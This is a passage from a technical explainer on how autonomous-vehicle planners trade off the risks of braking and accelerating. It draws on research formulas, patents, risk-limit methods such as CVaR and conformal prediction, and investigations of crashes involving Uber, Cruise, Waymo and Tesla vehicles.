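In one left turn at a T-junction, the egoistic planner went before an approaching vehicle reached the junction, while the collective and altruistic planners stopped and let it pass. Across all the scenarios, switching from the egoistic planner to the collective one raised the ego vehicle's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other vehicles by 8.4% to 22.3%. The switch hardly slowed the ego vehicle at the T-junctions, where the average distance it travelled fell from 52.3 metres to between 51.7 and 52.0. The altruistic planner had the highest total risk because it put the ego vehicle in much more danger without making the others consistently safer.

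Counting harm to everyone doesn't always favour braking. In one merge, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when it assumed other drivers could predict its movements well, but slowed down and took a larger gap further back when it assumed they were less certain.

These percentages measure modelled risk, not crashes, and the differences come mainly from uncertainty. The team found that their severity model behaved very differently when they switched to the other vehicle's point of view, so they changed only part of the speed calculation. We can therefore learn little from the results about how much worse a crash is for a cyclist than for someone in a car. The other vehicles also followed fixed paths, so their drivers' uncertainty couldn't affect whether anyone crashed, as it could in real traffic if a surprised driver reacted late.

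### Several principles in one formula

Geisslinger and colleagues, whose planner combines a risk limit with a weighted sum, also tried to decide how to share the risk. Their risk cost has four parts:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

- $J_B$ is the average risk across all road users. Minimising it means minimising total expected harm.
- $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, so it favours sharing risk equally.
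- $J_M$ is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, regardless of probability, raised to a power $\gamma$ of at least 1.
- $J_R$ reduces the weight of the risk to people who are responsible for the danger.

The parts can favour different actions. Suppose the chance of a rear impact in the cyclist example is 1% instead of 0.8%. The total risk of braking rises to 0.001, compared with 0.00092 for accelerating, so $J_B$ now favours accelerating. But $J_E$ favours braking, because the average difference is 0.00033 for braking and 0.0006 for accelerating. $J_M$ also favours braking, because the worst harm is 0.05 instead of 0.9.

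Accounting for responsibility can reverse the first result. If the planner halves the weight of the risk to the driver behind, who should have kept a safe distance, the total for braking falls to 0.00075, which is again lower than the total for accelerating. Geisslinger and colleagues hope this rule will also discourage pedestrians from stepping out just because they know the car will stop. They assign responsibility by working out where each road user could legally go. Drivers always bear a small share of responsibility, because heavy vehicles bring more danger to the road.

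Because $J_M$ ignores probability, it can far outweigh the other parts of the formula. With equal weights and $\gamma = 1$, a possible harm of 0.9 outweighs average risks of about 0.0003 by a factor of 3,000. Raising $\gamma$ to about 66 would reduce the 0.9 to 0.001, but it would also make a harm of 0.5 count for practically nothing.

The second weakness is in the responsibility term. As printed, the formula divides total risk by the number of road users but doesn't divide the reduction for responsibility. With three road users, a reduction of more than a third would reward the planner for increasing the responsible person's risk. Geisslinger and colleagues say their design prevents this, which is true only if both terms are divided in the same way.

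Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised the planner on philosophical grounds. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, they objected that its principles can directly oppose each other and that it takes some of them out of context. The rule about the worst harm, for instance, comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed protecting the worst-off as a principle for a society's basic institutions, so applying it to each lane change goes far beyond its original purpose.

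In 2,000 simulated scenarios, Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one and one that ignored risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users because most of the others were close to zero. Their planner exposed the ego vehicle to about the same risk as the selfish one did, but exposed other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. Total harm to other road users in the crashes that occurred was similar under these two planners, but there were too few crashes to draw a firm conclusion. The team used equal weights throughout and left out the responsibility term because the simulated traffic didn't react to the ego vehicle.

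### Does protecting others endanger the occupants?

Li and Okhrin used the first three parts of that formula as the risk cost for EthicAR. They trained it in 1,300 scenarios recorded by Waymo and tested it in 75 others. A selfish version counted only the ego vehicle's risk. They also trained a planner with no risk cost and another that subtracted the cost from the reward instead of capping the cost.

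| Planner | Average risk to ego vehicle | Average risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Everyone's risk, subtracted from reward | 0.045 | 0.158 |
| Selfish, cap 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Everyone's risk, cap 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Selfish, cap 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.157 |
| Everyone's risk, cap 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Selfish, cap 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Everyone's risk, cap 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |

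With the two tighter caps, counting everyone's risk also made the ego vehicle safer than the selfish version did. Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others benefits the occupants too. With the loosest cap, however, the selfish version protected the ego vehicle better. The results varied so much between scenarios that the spread was often about as large as the average.

The cap alone wasn't enough. EthicAR was trained to revisit rare, risky moments more often than ordinary driving. When it was trained without this, using a cap of 0.6, the average risk to others was 0.165, slightly higher than when the team subtracted the cost from the reward.

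The objective changed the manoeuvre in one test, where the car was behind a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. The planner with no risk cost tried to overtake and left the cyclist very little room, while EthicAR stayed behind.

Li and Okhrin's formula assigns zero risk whenever the most likely paths of two road users don't overlap, even if a small error in the forecast would mean a crash. They used the same formula to train and test the planner, so the test couldn't detect risks that the formula misses.

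### Total harm, the worst-off and the right of way

Minimising total expected harm treats everyone's safety as equally important. It also serves the self-interest of anyone who doesn't know whether they will be the occupant, the cyclist or the driver behind, because their prospects are best when the total is lowest.

The objection to minimising total harm is that a low total can hide an unfair distribution. Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, discuss a self-driving car travelling between a small car and a truck. Staying closer to the small car is safer for the self-driving car's own occupants, because hitting the truck would be worse for them. Staying closer to the truck is safer for others, but only because the people in the truck are better protected.

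Protecting the worst-off person puts the cyclist first in the example, since nobody else could suffer a harm of 0.9. Taken literally, this rule takes no account of probability, which leads to absurd results. Almost any movement near a pedestrian could conceivably kill them, so a planner following the rule would have to stay still, or accept a large chance of moderate injuries to avoid a tiny chance of a death. A more plausible version limits the risk to any one person, which includes the probability of harm.

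A third view rests on the philosopher Philippa Foot's argument, set out by Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, that the duty not to harm someone is stricter than the duty to help. If the cyclist has the right of way, accelerating across their path to spare others a rear impact creates a danger the cyclist was entitled not to face. Braking endangers the driver behind, but under traffic rules that driver should leave room for it. On this view, the car should brake even when braking carries a slightly higher total risk than accelerating (0.001 compared with 0.00092).

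The right of way is hard to defend as an absolute rule, though. If braking were a hundred times as dangerous as accelerating, few people would insist on following that rule. The right of way also doesn't settle cases in which both people have followed the rules.

Consent raises a similar problem, because the passengers chose to ride in the car but the cyclist didn't choose to share the road with it. Menon and Alexander cite an estimate that introducing automated cars as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers would save 500,000 more lives over fifty years than a more cautious policy, but they point out that some groups could still face more danger than before without having agreed to it. They want developers to tell the public about such trade-offs, for example if a car puts its passengers before pedestrians. Disclosure would allow people to object, but a cyclist still couldn't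 opt out. Menon and Alexander acknowledge that nobody explicitly consented to the risks from human drivers either.

Surveys don't resolve the dispute, because people's answers depend on the options they are given. Hölzer discusses a study that let people choose to treat both sides equally instead of forcing them to favour one. With that option, the share who wanted to save people of high social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%. A recent book by Paulo and Kirchmair reports that 81.6% still preferred to save the larger number of people. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary data and found that the figures appear to be reversed, with 81.6% choosing equal treatment and 17.9% choosing to save more lives.

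### The German rule on personal characteristics

Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act requires a driverless vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must give the highest priority to protecting human life. If it can't avoid endangering human lives, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics. These rules come from the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, a bill to move driverless vehicles from trials into regular operation, which became law in 2021.

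The rule can conflict with minimising expected harm. An 80-year-old is more likely than a 20-year-old to die from the same impact, so an accurate severity model would include age. A planner using that model would protect the older person more, while one that counted the years of life at stake would tend to protect the younger person more. Geisslinger and colleagues avoid both outcomes by leaving age, gender and quality of life out of their model. They distinguish pedestrians and cyclists from people in vehicles, which seems compatible with the rule because the distinction depends on how well someone is protected rather than who they are.

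Section 1e doesn't specify how much risk a car may take to save time, or whether it should endanger one person to protect five. It also can't guarantee equal protection. Hölzer notes that children are harder for sensors to detect because they are small, and that training data may contain too few examples of some groups. A car that detects a child half a second later than an adult has less time to brake, even if its planner gives both lives the same weight.

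## What do crashes and investigations show?

Companies seldom publish the rules their cars use to choose between stopping and going, although anyone can check the weights in a published research planner. The evidence comes mostly from recall filings, crash investigations, patents and technical papers, all of which have gaps. For example, companies write their own recall filings. Investigators also see more than the public does. When Cruise (2024) released a technical report on one of its robotaxi crashes, most of the planner's description was blacked out.

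Official data don't fill these gaps. In a letter to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Senator Markey's office (2026) complained of "dangerous gaps" in the data the agency collects on automated vehicles. Even complete crash data might not show which other manoeuvres a planner had evaluated.

### What companies have patented

Patents describe decision rules in more detail, but a company can patent an idea and never use it. Uber had already sold its self-driving business when the patent office granted two of the patents below.

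*Tree Policy Planning For Autonomous Vehicle Driving Solutions* (Russell and Scotti for Waymo, 2021) describes a planner that prepares a main plan and a fallback. The main plan can be based on another driver's most likely action, or on the action that would let the car make the most progress. The planner then evaluates other things the driver might do, such as failing to give way, and finds the point on the route where the resulting risk would exceed a maximum. It works out a fallback plan and a place to switch to it, then adjusts the main plan so that switching wouldn't be too uncomfortable.

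In the York example, the main plan might rely on the truck turning off before the junction, and the fallback might be to stop at the line. The car would approach more slowly so that it could still stop once the truck driver's intention became clear. Planning this way gives some value to being able to stop, which the lowest-predicted-risk rule leaves out.

*Motion planning system of an autonomous vehicle* (Wilkinson, Uber, 2022) takes a similar approach. The planner calculates the positions and speeds from which the car can still stop before a possible collision, given how hard it may brake and how quickly it may increase its braking. It then limits the car's speed until a decision point, so that the car slows down even for objects it will probably not meet.

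The patent closest to the risk formula is *Autonomous vehicle control based on risk-based interactions* (Deng, Marchetti-Bowick and colleagues, 2022). Its planner combines the probability of meeting an object with the car's speed at that moment. It can also include hypothetical objects in places the sensors can't see, such as the motorbike behind the York truck. Impacts on different parts of the car can have different severities, with the front rated worst. But the planner looks for a speed profile that meets certain thresholds, such as the highest speed at which the car wouldn't touch the object.

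All three documents therefore rely on limits to risk or speed, and none presents a rule that simply chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest predicted risk.

### The Cruise car that braked in mid-turn

Cruise came close to describing such a rule when it explained a crash on 3 June 2022. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), a driverless car was making an unprotected left turn, across oncoming traffic that no signal was holding back. An oncoming car was travelling at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. The Cruise car predicted that the other car would turn right, into its path.

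A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked the Cruise car hard to avoid a front-end collision. The other car then left the turning lane, went straight and hit the Cruise car's rear right side. Cruise said its system had faced "two different risk scenarios" and picked the option that seemed less likely to end in a serious crash.

This is good evidence that the predicted severity of a crash mattered to the decision, or at least that Cruise understood its software that way. Cruise doesn't say whether the planner calculated a risk for each option or simply braked whenever it predicted a severe frontal crash. It also doesn't say whether accelerating was an option, or whether the planner accounted for the chance that a stopped car would be hit.

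If the planner did compare risks, a wrong forecast isn't the only possible explanation. Suppose the other car turns right with probability $q$. Continuing then causes a frontal crash of severity $s_f$, while braking causes a side crash of severity $s_r$ if the other car goes straight. Braking has the lower risk when

$$q > \frac{s_r}{s_f + s_r}$$

If the frontal crash would be three times as severe, the planner should brake whenever the chance of a right turn is above 25%. So braking could be correct under the planner's rule even when it predicts that the other car will go straight.

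The other car's speed suggests that the forecast was poor. A car cornering firmly, at 5 metres per second squared, can take a bend with a radius of 12 metres at about 17 mph. Slowing to that speed from 40 mph takes 26 metres of braking at the same rate. If the other car was closer to the turn than that and hadn't slowed down, it was unlikely to turn. Cruise gives no distances, so we can't check whether it was that close.

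Cruise reports one such incident in over 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. With a single event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 22,000 turns to one in 4.9 million. The figure also doesn't include how often the reflexive planner braked or how many crashes it prevented, so it can't show whether the planner did more good than harm.

Cruise disabled unprotected left turns across its fleet and reduced the area its cars served. On 6 July it released software with better predictions, then gradually brought the turns back. Cruise says the new software would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash, but it doesn't say whether that meant continuing, accelerating or waiting before the turn. It also doesn't mention changing how the planner weighed the two dangers.

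The police found the other driver mostly at fault, and Cruise called the recall report voluntary. A longer version, Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), adds that NHTSA had suggested filing it.

### Uber's one-second delay

In 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major US transport accidents, obtained the car's data and a detailed account of its emergency rules, so its decision rule is unusually well documented.

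| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Detected the pedestrian as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Changed this to an unknown, stationary object |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object" several times |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Changed to a stationary bicycle |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Changed back to an unknown object and planned to steer around it |
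| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Predicted a bicycle in the car's path and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The car slowed slightly before the delay ended, but this was for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to the pedestrian.

Each time the software reclassified the object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that the pedestrian was steadily crossing the road. The system could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, which it never did here.

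The delay was a deliberate feature called action suppression. It began whenever avoiding a collision would need braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The software then held off braking for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

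If braking within those limits could still prevent the collision after the delay, the car would brake. Otherwise, it would only slow gradually and alert the operator. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

Under these rules, Uber's software did not brake hard when it couldn't prevent a crash. A planner that minimised expected severity would normally brake hard in that situation, because even an unavoidable collision does less harm at a lower speed.

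The recorded speeds show that Uber's rules for delaying and limiting braking made the impact much faster. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had started braking then, within Uber's limits, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph instead of 39. The difference is small because Uber limited how quickly braking could increase, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. Braking immediately at 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. The police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 times the acceleration due to gravity, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had worked instantly.

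If the car had made a correct forecast 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 243 feet (74 metres) away, it could have stopped by braking at only 2.7 metres per second squared.

Uber had good reason to worry about false alarms, but the car could have braked moderately while it checked the hazard, then released the brakes if the alarm was false. Uber instead relied on the operator, but the system gave no alert when the delay began. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about one second before impact. The Volvo's factory-fitted collision-avoidance system was off during Uber's tests.

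After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and to brake as hard as allowed even when a collision was unavoidable.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

Cruise released a technical report on a crash that happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan and a Cruise robotaxi set off side by side from a traffic light. The Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and threw the person into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian about 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did.

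Engineers at Exponent, a consultancy Cruise hired to find the cause, reconstructed the robotaxi's speed. The robotaxi was traveling at 17.6 mph when the Nissan hit the pedestrian, and it sped up to 19.1 mph. It then braked and steered slightly to the right a quarter of a second before striking the pedestrian at 18.6 mph.

The robotaxi was speeding up to pull away from the light, not to escape danger. Its software predicted that neither the Nissan nor the pedestrian would enter its lane. Their predicted paths had become consistent with a collision between them, but the planner checked only whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's own. It didn't account for the possibility that one road user could knock another into the lane.

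Exponent concludes that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, and that a human driver probably couldn't have. The conclusion about the robotaxi is hard to reconcile with the recorded speeds. From 17.6 mph, a car that waits one second and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 12 metres, and the robotaxi travelled about 23 metres between the two collisions. Recognising in time that a collision in the next lane was a reason to brake was probably harder than stopping within that distance.

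The robotaxi stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with the pedestrian underneath, reaching 7.7 mph.

According to Exponent, the software estimated a collision's severity, partly from what the car had hit and where, and used the estimate to choose how to stop. A frontal collision with a pedestrian would have led to an emergency stop. But just before impact, the lidar sensors used for this check detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software wrongly recorded a side impact, which called for the less urgent response of moving to the outermost lane before stopping. The car was already in that lane, but the software didn't register this because of an error in its map.

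The manoeuvre is meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition away from traffic. The published evidence suggests that the car had a fixed response for each type of collision. It doesn't show that the planner compared the risk of moving with the risk of staying still, although the blacked-out pages could contain more evidence.

The robotaxi finally stopped because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a fault. A side camera had shown the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. Exponent believed an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and investigated before driving on.

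### Teslas at red lights and Waymos at school buses

Several current investigations concern cars that went when they should have stopped. In October 2025, NHTSA opened one into 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, a system that requires the driver to pay attention and intervene. According to Carrier Management (2025), the agency was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes. Some cars had run red lights, and others had driven the wrong way. The count later rose to at least 80, including 62 reports from drivers, according to All Global News' *Tesla FSD Red Light & Lane Crossing Complaints Surge*.

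The red-light case began as a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of an NHTSA investigation. NHTSA has since moved a different Tesla investigation to the next stage, an engineering analysis, but that one concerns poor visibility, according to the agency's summary. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that upgrade and lists the red-light case as still active.

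A car might run a red light because it failed to detect the light, matched the wrong light to its lane or learned bad habits from human driving. It might also have estimated that going was less risky than braking. The published reports don't show which explanation is correct, so they aren't evidence that Tesla's software compares the risks of stopping and going.

Waymo's cars have repeatedly passed stopped school buses. In September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta "failed to remain stopped" for a bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and NHTSA then opened an investigation. Waymo issued a recall that December, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

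Waymo vehicles continued to pass stopped school buses after the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another on 25 March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

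The January case shows why it is risky to infer a planner's rule from a car's movements. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) reports that the car passed the bus because of a mistake by remote assistance, the people who help Waymo's cars from a distance. "Determines" is too strong, because the NTSB's findings are preliminary. But on the current evidence, the decision to go wasn't the planner's alone. There is no basis for assuming that the other passes had the same cause.

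### The police traffic break

On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while debris was cleared. A passenger in the front row filmed a driverless Waymo trying to get past them. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes the car edging towards a gap and hesitating. A patrol car swerved to block it, and the Waymo went back to wait with the other traffic.

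Three Waymos entered a closed construction area on Highway 101. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions.

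Waymo also paused driverless freeway trips in other states. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it can resume those trips in California. In late November, Waymo recalled 4,488 robotaxis after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, but Hale's *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (2026) reports that it had no final fix.

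Nobody outside Waymo knows why the car tried to pass, so any explanation is a guess. The car may not have recognised the patrol cars' movements as an order to wait. Its planning horizon may also have been too short. At 65 mph, even an eight-second forecast covers only about 230 metres, so people clearing debris further ahead would add nothing to the predicted risk. The video shows the car hesitating, but that could be because its risk estimates were changing, a rule blocked the manoeuvre or it was waiting for remote help.

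### Has a robotaxi avoided a crash by accelerating?

None of these filings and investigations describes a robotaxi avoiding a crash by accelerating. That is weak evidence that it never happens, because crashes and traffic violations prompt investigations, but an avoided crash usually leaves no official record.

The closest example is the 2022 Cruise crash, in which the Cruise car stopped and the other car hit its rear. The Cruise car might have cleared the other car's path if it had kept going. But if the other driver had turned right as predicted, continuing could have caused the frontal crash that the reflexive planner stopped the car to avoid.

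Engineers would need more than a video of a near miss to show that accelerating prevented a crash. They would need the car's recorded data and a simulation of what would have happened if it had braked, including how the other driver would have reacted. To show that the car accelerated because its planner estimated that this was less risky than braking, they would need the planner's estimates from that moment, which companies rarely publish.

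## Which rules constrain or replace the comparison?

Engineers can limit the risk allowed for a manoeuvre, as in some of the patents in the last section, or ignore probabilities and require the car always to have a safe manoeuvre available. The yellow-light example is a good test of such rules because its two options risk different kinds of crash. Braking has a 0.5% chance of a rear impact at 5 metres per second, and accelerating has a 0.1% chance of a side impact at 20 metres per second.

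### Limits on risk

Engineers call a risk threshold a chance constraint if it applies to the probability of a collision:

$$P(\text{collision} \mid \tau) \le \delta$$

Here $\tau$ is the trajectory and $\delta$ is the limit. Khonji, Dias and Seneviratne (2019), in *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles*, suggest that policymakers could set $\delta$, which would make the amount of risk a car may take a public decision. If no plan met the limit, the software could identify the source of the risk and prompt the passenger to accept, say, a later arrival. The paper is a proposal and includes no tests.

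In the yellow-light example, braking and accelerating both meet a 1% limit on the chance of a crash, so the planner needs another criterion to choose between them. Only accelerating meets a 0.3% limit. If the limit instead applies to the chance of a crash times the square of the impact speed, braking scores 0.125 and accelerating 0.4, so only braking meets a limit of 0.2.

A 0.1% limit on the chance of a crash in each manoeuvre can be far too loose. A car that passed five junctions per mile with that risk at each would crash about 5,000 times per million miles, compared with about four times for the human drivers in the Waymo comparison. Because the limit is only a ceiling, meeting it is little evidence of safety unless most manoeuvres are far below it.

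Mustafa and colleagues limited risk to 5% at the most dangerous moment of a plan. Their planner calculates risk by multiplying the probability of a collision by a severity based on closing speed, and it gives later harm less weight. For two vehicles of equal mass closing at 10 metres per second, the printed formula gives a severity of 5, so the limit allows a collision probability of about 1% at that moment, before any discount for later harm. A plan with several such moments could have a total risk above 5%.

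*Safe Non-conservative Planning For Autonomous Vehicles* (Baker, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a patent application from the company isee, proposes a risk budget for a whole journey or part of one. Each action uses up some of the budget, and if the next action would use more than remains, the car makes an emergency stop. The budget accounts for risk that builds up over many small decisions.

One version also requires the car to keep enough of its risk limit in reserve for an emergency stop after its next action. Suppose the yellow-light car can take only another 0.3% risk. Accelerating would use 0.1%, leaving 0.2%, but an emergency stop carries a 0.5% risk. The rule therefore rejects accelerating, and the car stops immediately, even though stopping also exceeds the 0.3% it had left.

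A threshold can also contain a hidden judgement about costs. Lefèvre, Bajcsy and Laugier (2013), in *Probabilistic Decision Making for Collision Avoidance Systems*, consider a system that either brakes or does nothing. If a false alarm costs $c_1$ and failing to brake before a collision costs $c_2$, braking has the lower expected cost when the collision probability is above

$$\lambda = \frac{c_1}{c_1 + c_2}$$

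They set $\lambda$ to 0.3, which treats a false alarm as 43% as bad as a missed collision. Few people would choose that ratio if asked. The value of 0.3 came from tuning an earlier system for accuracy. The "collision probability" was the probability that a driver was doing something others wouldn't expect from the traffic rules.

### The worst few per cent

Two manoeuvres can have the same average harm even though one of them occasionally kills someone. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over only the worst outcomes. For a cost $C$ and a level $\sigma$ between 0 and 1, it is

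$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\sigma(C) = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{1}{1-\sigma}\, E\left[\max(0,\, C - t)\right] \right\}$$

With $\sigma = 0.95$, this is the average cost of the worst 5% of outcomes. The minimising value of $t$ is the cost at which the worst 5% begins.

The table applies it to the yellow-light example, where the penalty is the square of the impact speed, or zero if there is no crash.

| Outcomes averaged | Braking | Accelerating |
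|---|---|---|
| All | 0.125 | 0.4 |
| Worst 5% | 2.5 | 8 |
| Worst 0.5% | 25 | 80 |
| Worst 0.1% | 25 | 400 |

If crashes are rare enough that they all fall within the worst 5% of outcomes, averaging over that 5% multiplies the expected harm of both stopping and accelerating by 20. Their ratio stays the same, so the usual 5% setting doesn't affect the choice unless other outcomes, such as near misses, also count as harm.

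Averaging over a smaller tail can change the decision. If the chance of a side impact were 0.02%, a planner using the ordinary average would accelerate, because accelerating would score 0.08 and braking 0.125, with lower scores being better. A planner using the average over the worst 0.1% of outcomes would brake, because braking would score 25 and accelerating 80. It would need a great many sampled futures to estimate that average, since even 10,000 would put only ten in the tail.

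CVaR also protects against some errors in the forecast. It equals the highest average cost that can result from changing the predicted probabilities, provided that no outcome becomes more than $1/(1-\sigma)$ times as likely. At $\sigma = 0.95$, CVaR accounts for a danger being up to 20 times as likely as predicted. It can't help with a red-light runner whom the predictor has left out, because multiplying a probability of zero by 20 still gives zero.

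### Pessimistic forecasts

*RAP* (Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues, 2022) puts the caution into the predictor instead of the planner. It starts with a neural network trained to forecast people's movements and adds a second network that makes dangerous futures more common among the samples. Training adjusts the second network until the average cost of its samples matches the CVaR of the original forecast. It also keeps the new forecast as close to the original as possible, and penalises underestimates of risk more heavily than overestimates.

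The planner can then minimise an ordinary average and still act cautiously. It also needs fewer samples, because the second network has already learned which futures are dangerous.

The team tested this in a simulation of a car approaching a pedestrian who crosses either slowly or quickly. They then slowed all the pedestrians by 25% without retraining the predictor. The table shows the average danger over 500 runs, measured by a score based on time to collision. Before the slowdown, ordinary forecasts and an ordinary average gave a score of 0.23.

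| Forecast | Sampled futures | What the planner minimises | Cost with slower pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64 | Average | 0.44 |
| Ordinary | 64 | Worst 5% | 0.37 |
| Pessimistic | 64 | Average | 0.34 |
| Ordinary | 1 | Worst 5% | 0.46 |
| Pessimistic | 1 | Average | 0.34 |

With 64 sampled futures, it made little difference whether the caution was in the planner or the predictor. With one sampled future, only the pessimistic predictor helped, because a planner focusing on the worst 5% of futures had only that one to consider.

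In one run, the planner nearly hit the pedestrian after about four seconds when it sampled a single ordinary future, and it came just as close when it minimised conditional value at risk (CVaR). When it used one pessimistic future, the car slowed down at about three seconds and left the pedestrian more room.

In the yellow-light example, this method should give the same answer as CVaR, provided the predictor takes the car's manoeuvre into account. The pessimistic future is a slow reaction from the driver behind if the car brakes, or someone entering from the side if it accelerates. A predictor that exaggerated only one of these would distort the comparison.

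Nishimura and colleagues encountered a problem of this kind with recorded Waymo data, where the predictor didn't receive the car's plan. In one scene, it exaggerated the danger to a car by treating it as going straight ahead when it didn't. They also warn that the method may be inadequate for extremely unlikely catastrophes, and that it can be too pessimistic because it forecasts each road user separately and ignores how they might avoid one another.

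### Requiring going to win clearly

The simplest change to the lowest-predicted-risk rule is to add a margin. The car goes only if

$$\hat{R}(\text{go}) + m < \hat{R}(\text{stop})$$

where $m$ is the amount by which going must beat stopping. A margin gives some weight to the fact that braking is easier to reverse, and it stops the car from going because of a tiny difference between two noisy estimates.

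At the yellow light, accelerating is 0.4 percentage points less likely than braking to lead to a collision. If the planner compares only collision probability and requires accelerating to be safer by a set margin, the car can accelerate with a margin of 0.3 points but not with one of 0.5. If the planner also considers severity, the car brakes even when no margin is required.

In the earlier example, noise made a slightly more dangerous accelerating trajectory look safer than stopping 37% of the time. Requiring the trajectory to look safer by at least 0.3 points would reduce that to 9%. With ten such trajectories and independent errors, at least one would still meet this requirement 62% of the time, so the margin has to grow with the number of options.

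A margin doesn't correct a consistent error. When the predictor left out the red-light runner, going looked less than half as dangerous as stopping but was actually twice as dangerous, so the car could choose to go even with a large margin. The margin also has to change once the car is in the conflict zone, where a bias towards stopping could leave the car in the path of other traffic.

### Bounds from past errors

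Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past mistakes to decide how much room to leave. Engineers collect $n$ earlier forecasts, measure how far each was from the true position, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. They then take the error in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

on that list, where $\alpha$ is the share of misses they will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 past forecasts and $\alpha = 1\%$, this is the 198th smallest error. A circle of that radius around a new forecast contains the true position at least 99% of the time.

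The guarantee requires only that the new case resemble the old ones closely enough that its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, and the predictor doesn't have to be correct. Worse forecasts produce larger circles and so make the rule more cautious, which avoids probability dilution.

Suppose the circle three seconds ahead has a radius of 6 metres. If the driver behind the yellow-light car is predicted to stop 4 metres short of it, the circle reaches the car and the rule forbids braking. If the nearest cross traffic is waiting 10 metres from the conflict zone, its circle doesn't reach the zone and the rule allows accelerating.

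That answer could easily be wrong, because the 99% is an average over all cases. If one driver in 500 runs the red light, the circle can miss every one of those drivers and still meet the 99% guarantee. A 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999 past cases and still allows one miss in a thousand, which is at least as large as the crash probability we are trying to judge.

The guarantee can also fail when the car changes its behaviour. For example, errors collected while it waited at junctions don't show how drivers respond when it pulls out.

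### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017. It uses minimum distances instead of probabilities. For two vehicles in the same lane, the one behind must keep at least

$$d = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

The formula assumes that the front vehicle, traveling at $v_f$, suddenly brakes at $b_{\max}$, and that the rear vehicle, traveling at $v_r$, accelerates at $a$ for a response time $\rho$, then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder.

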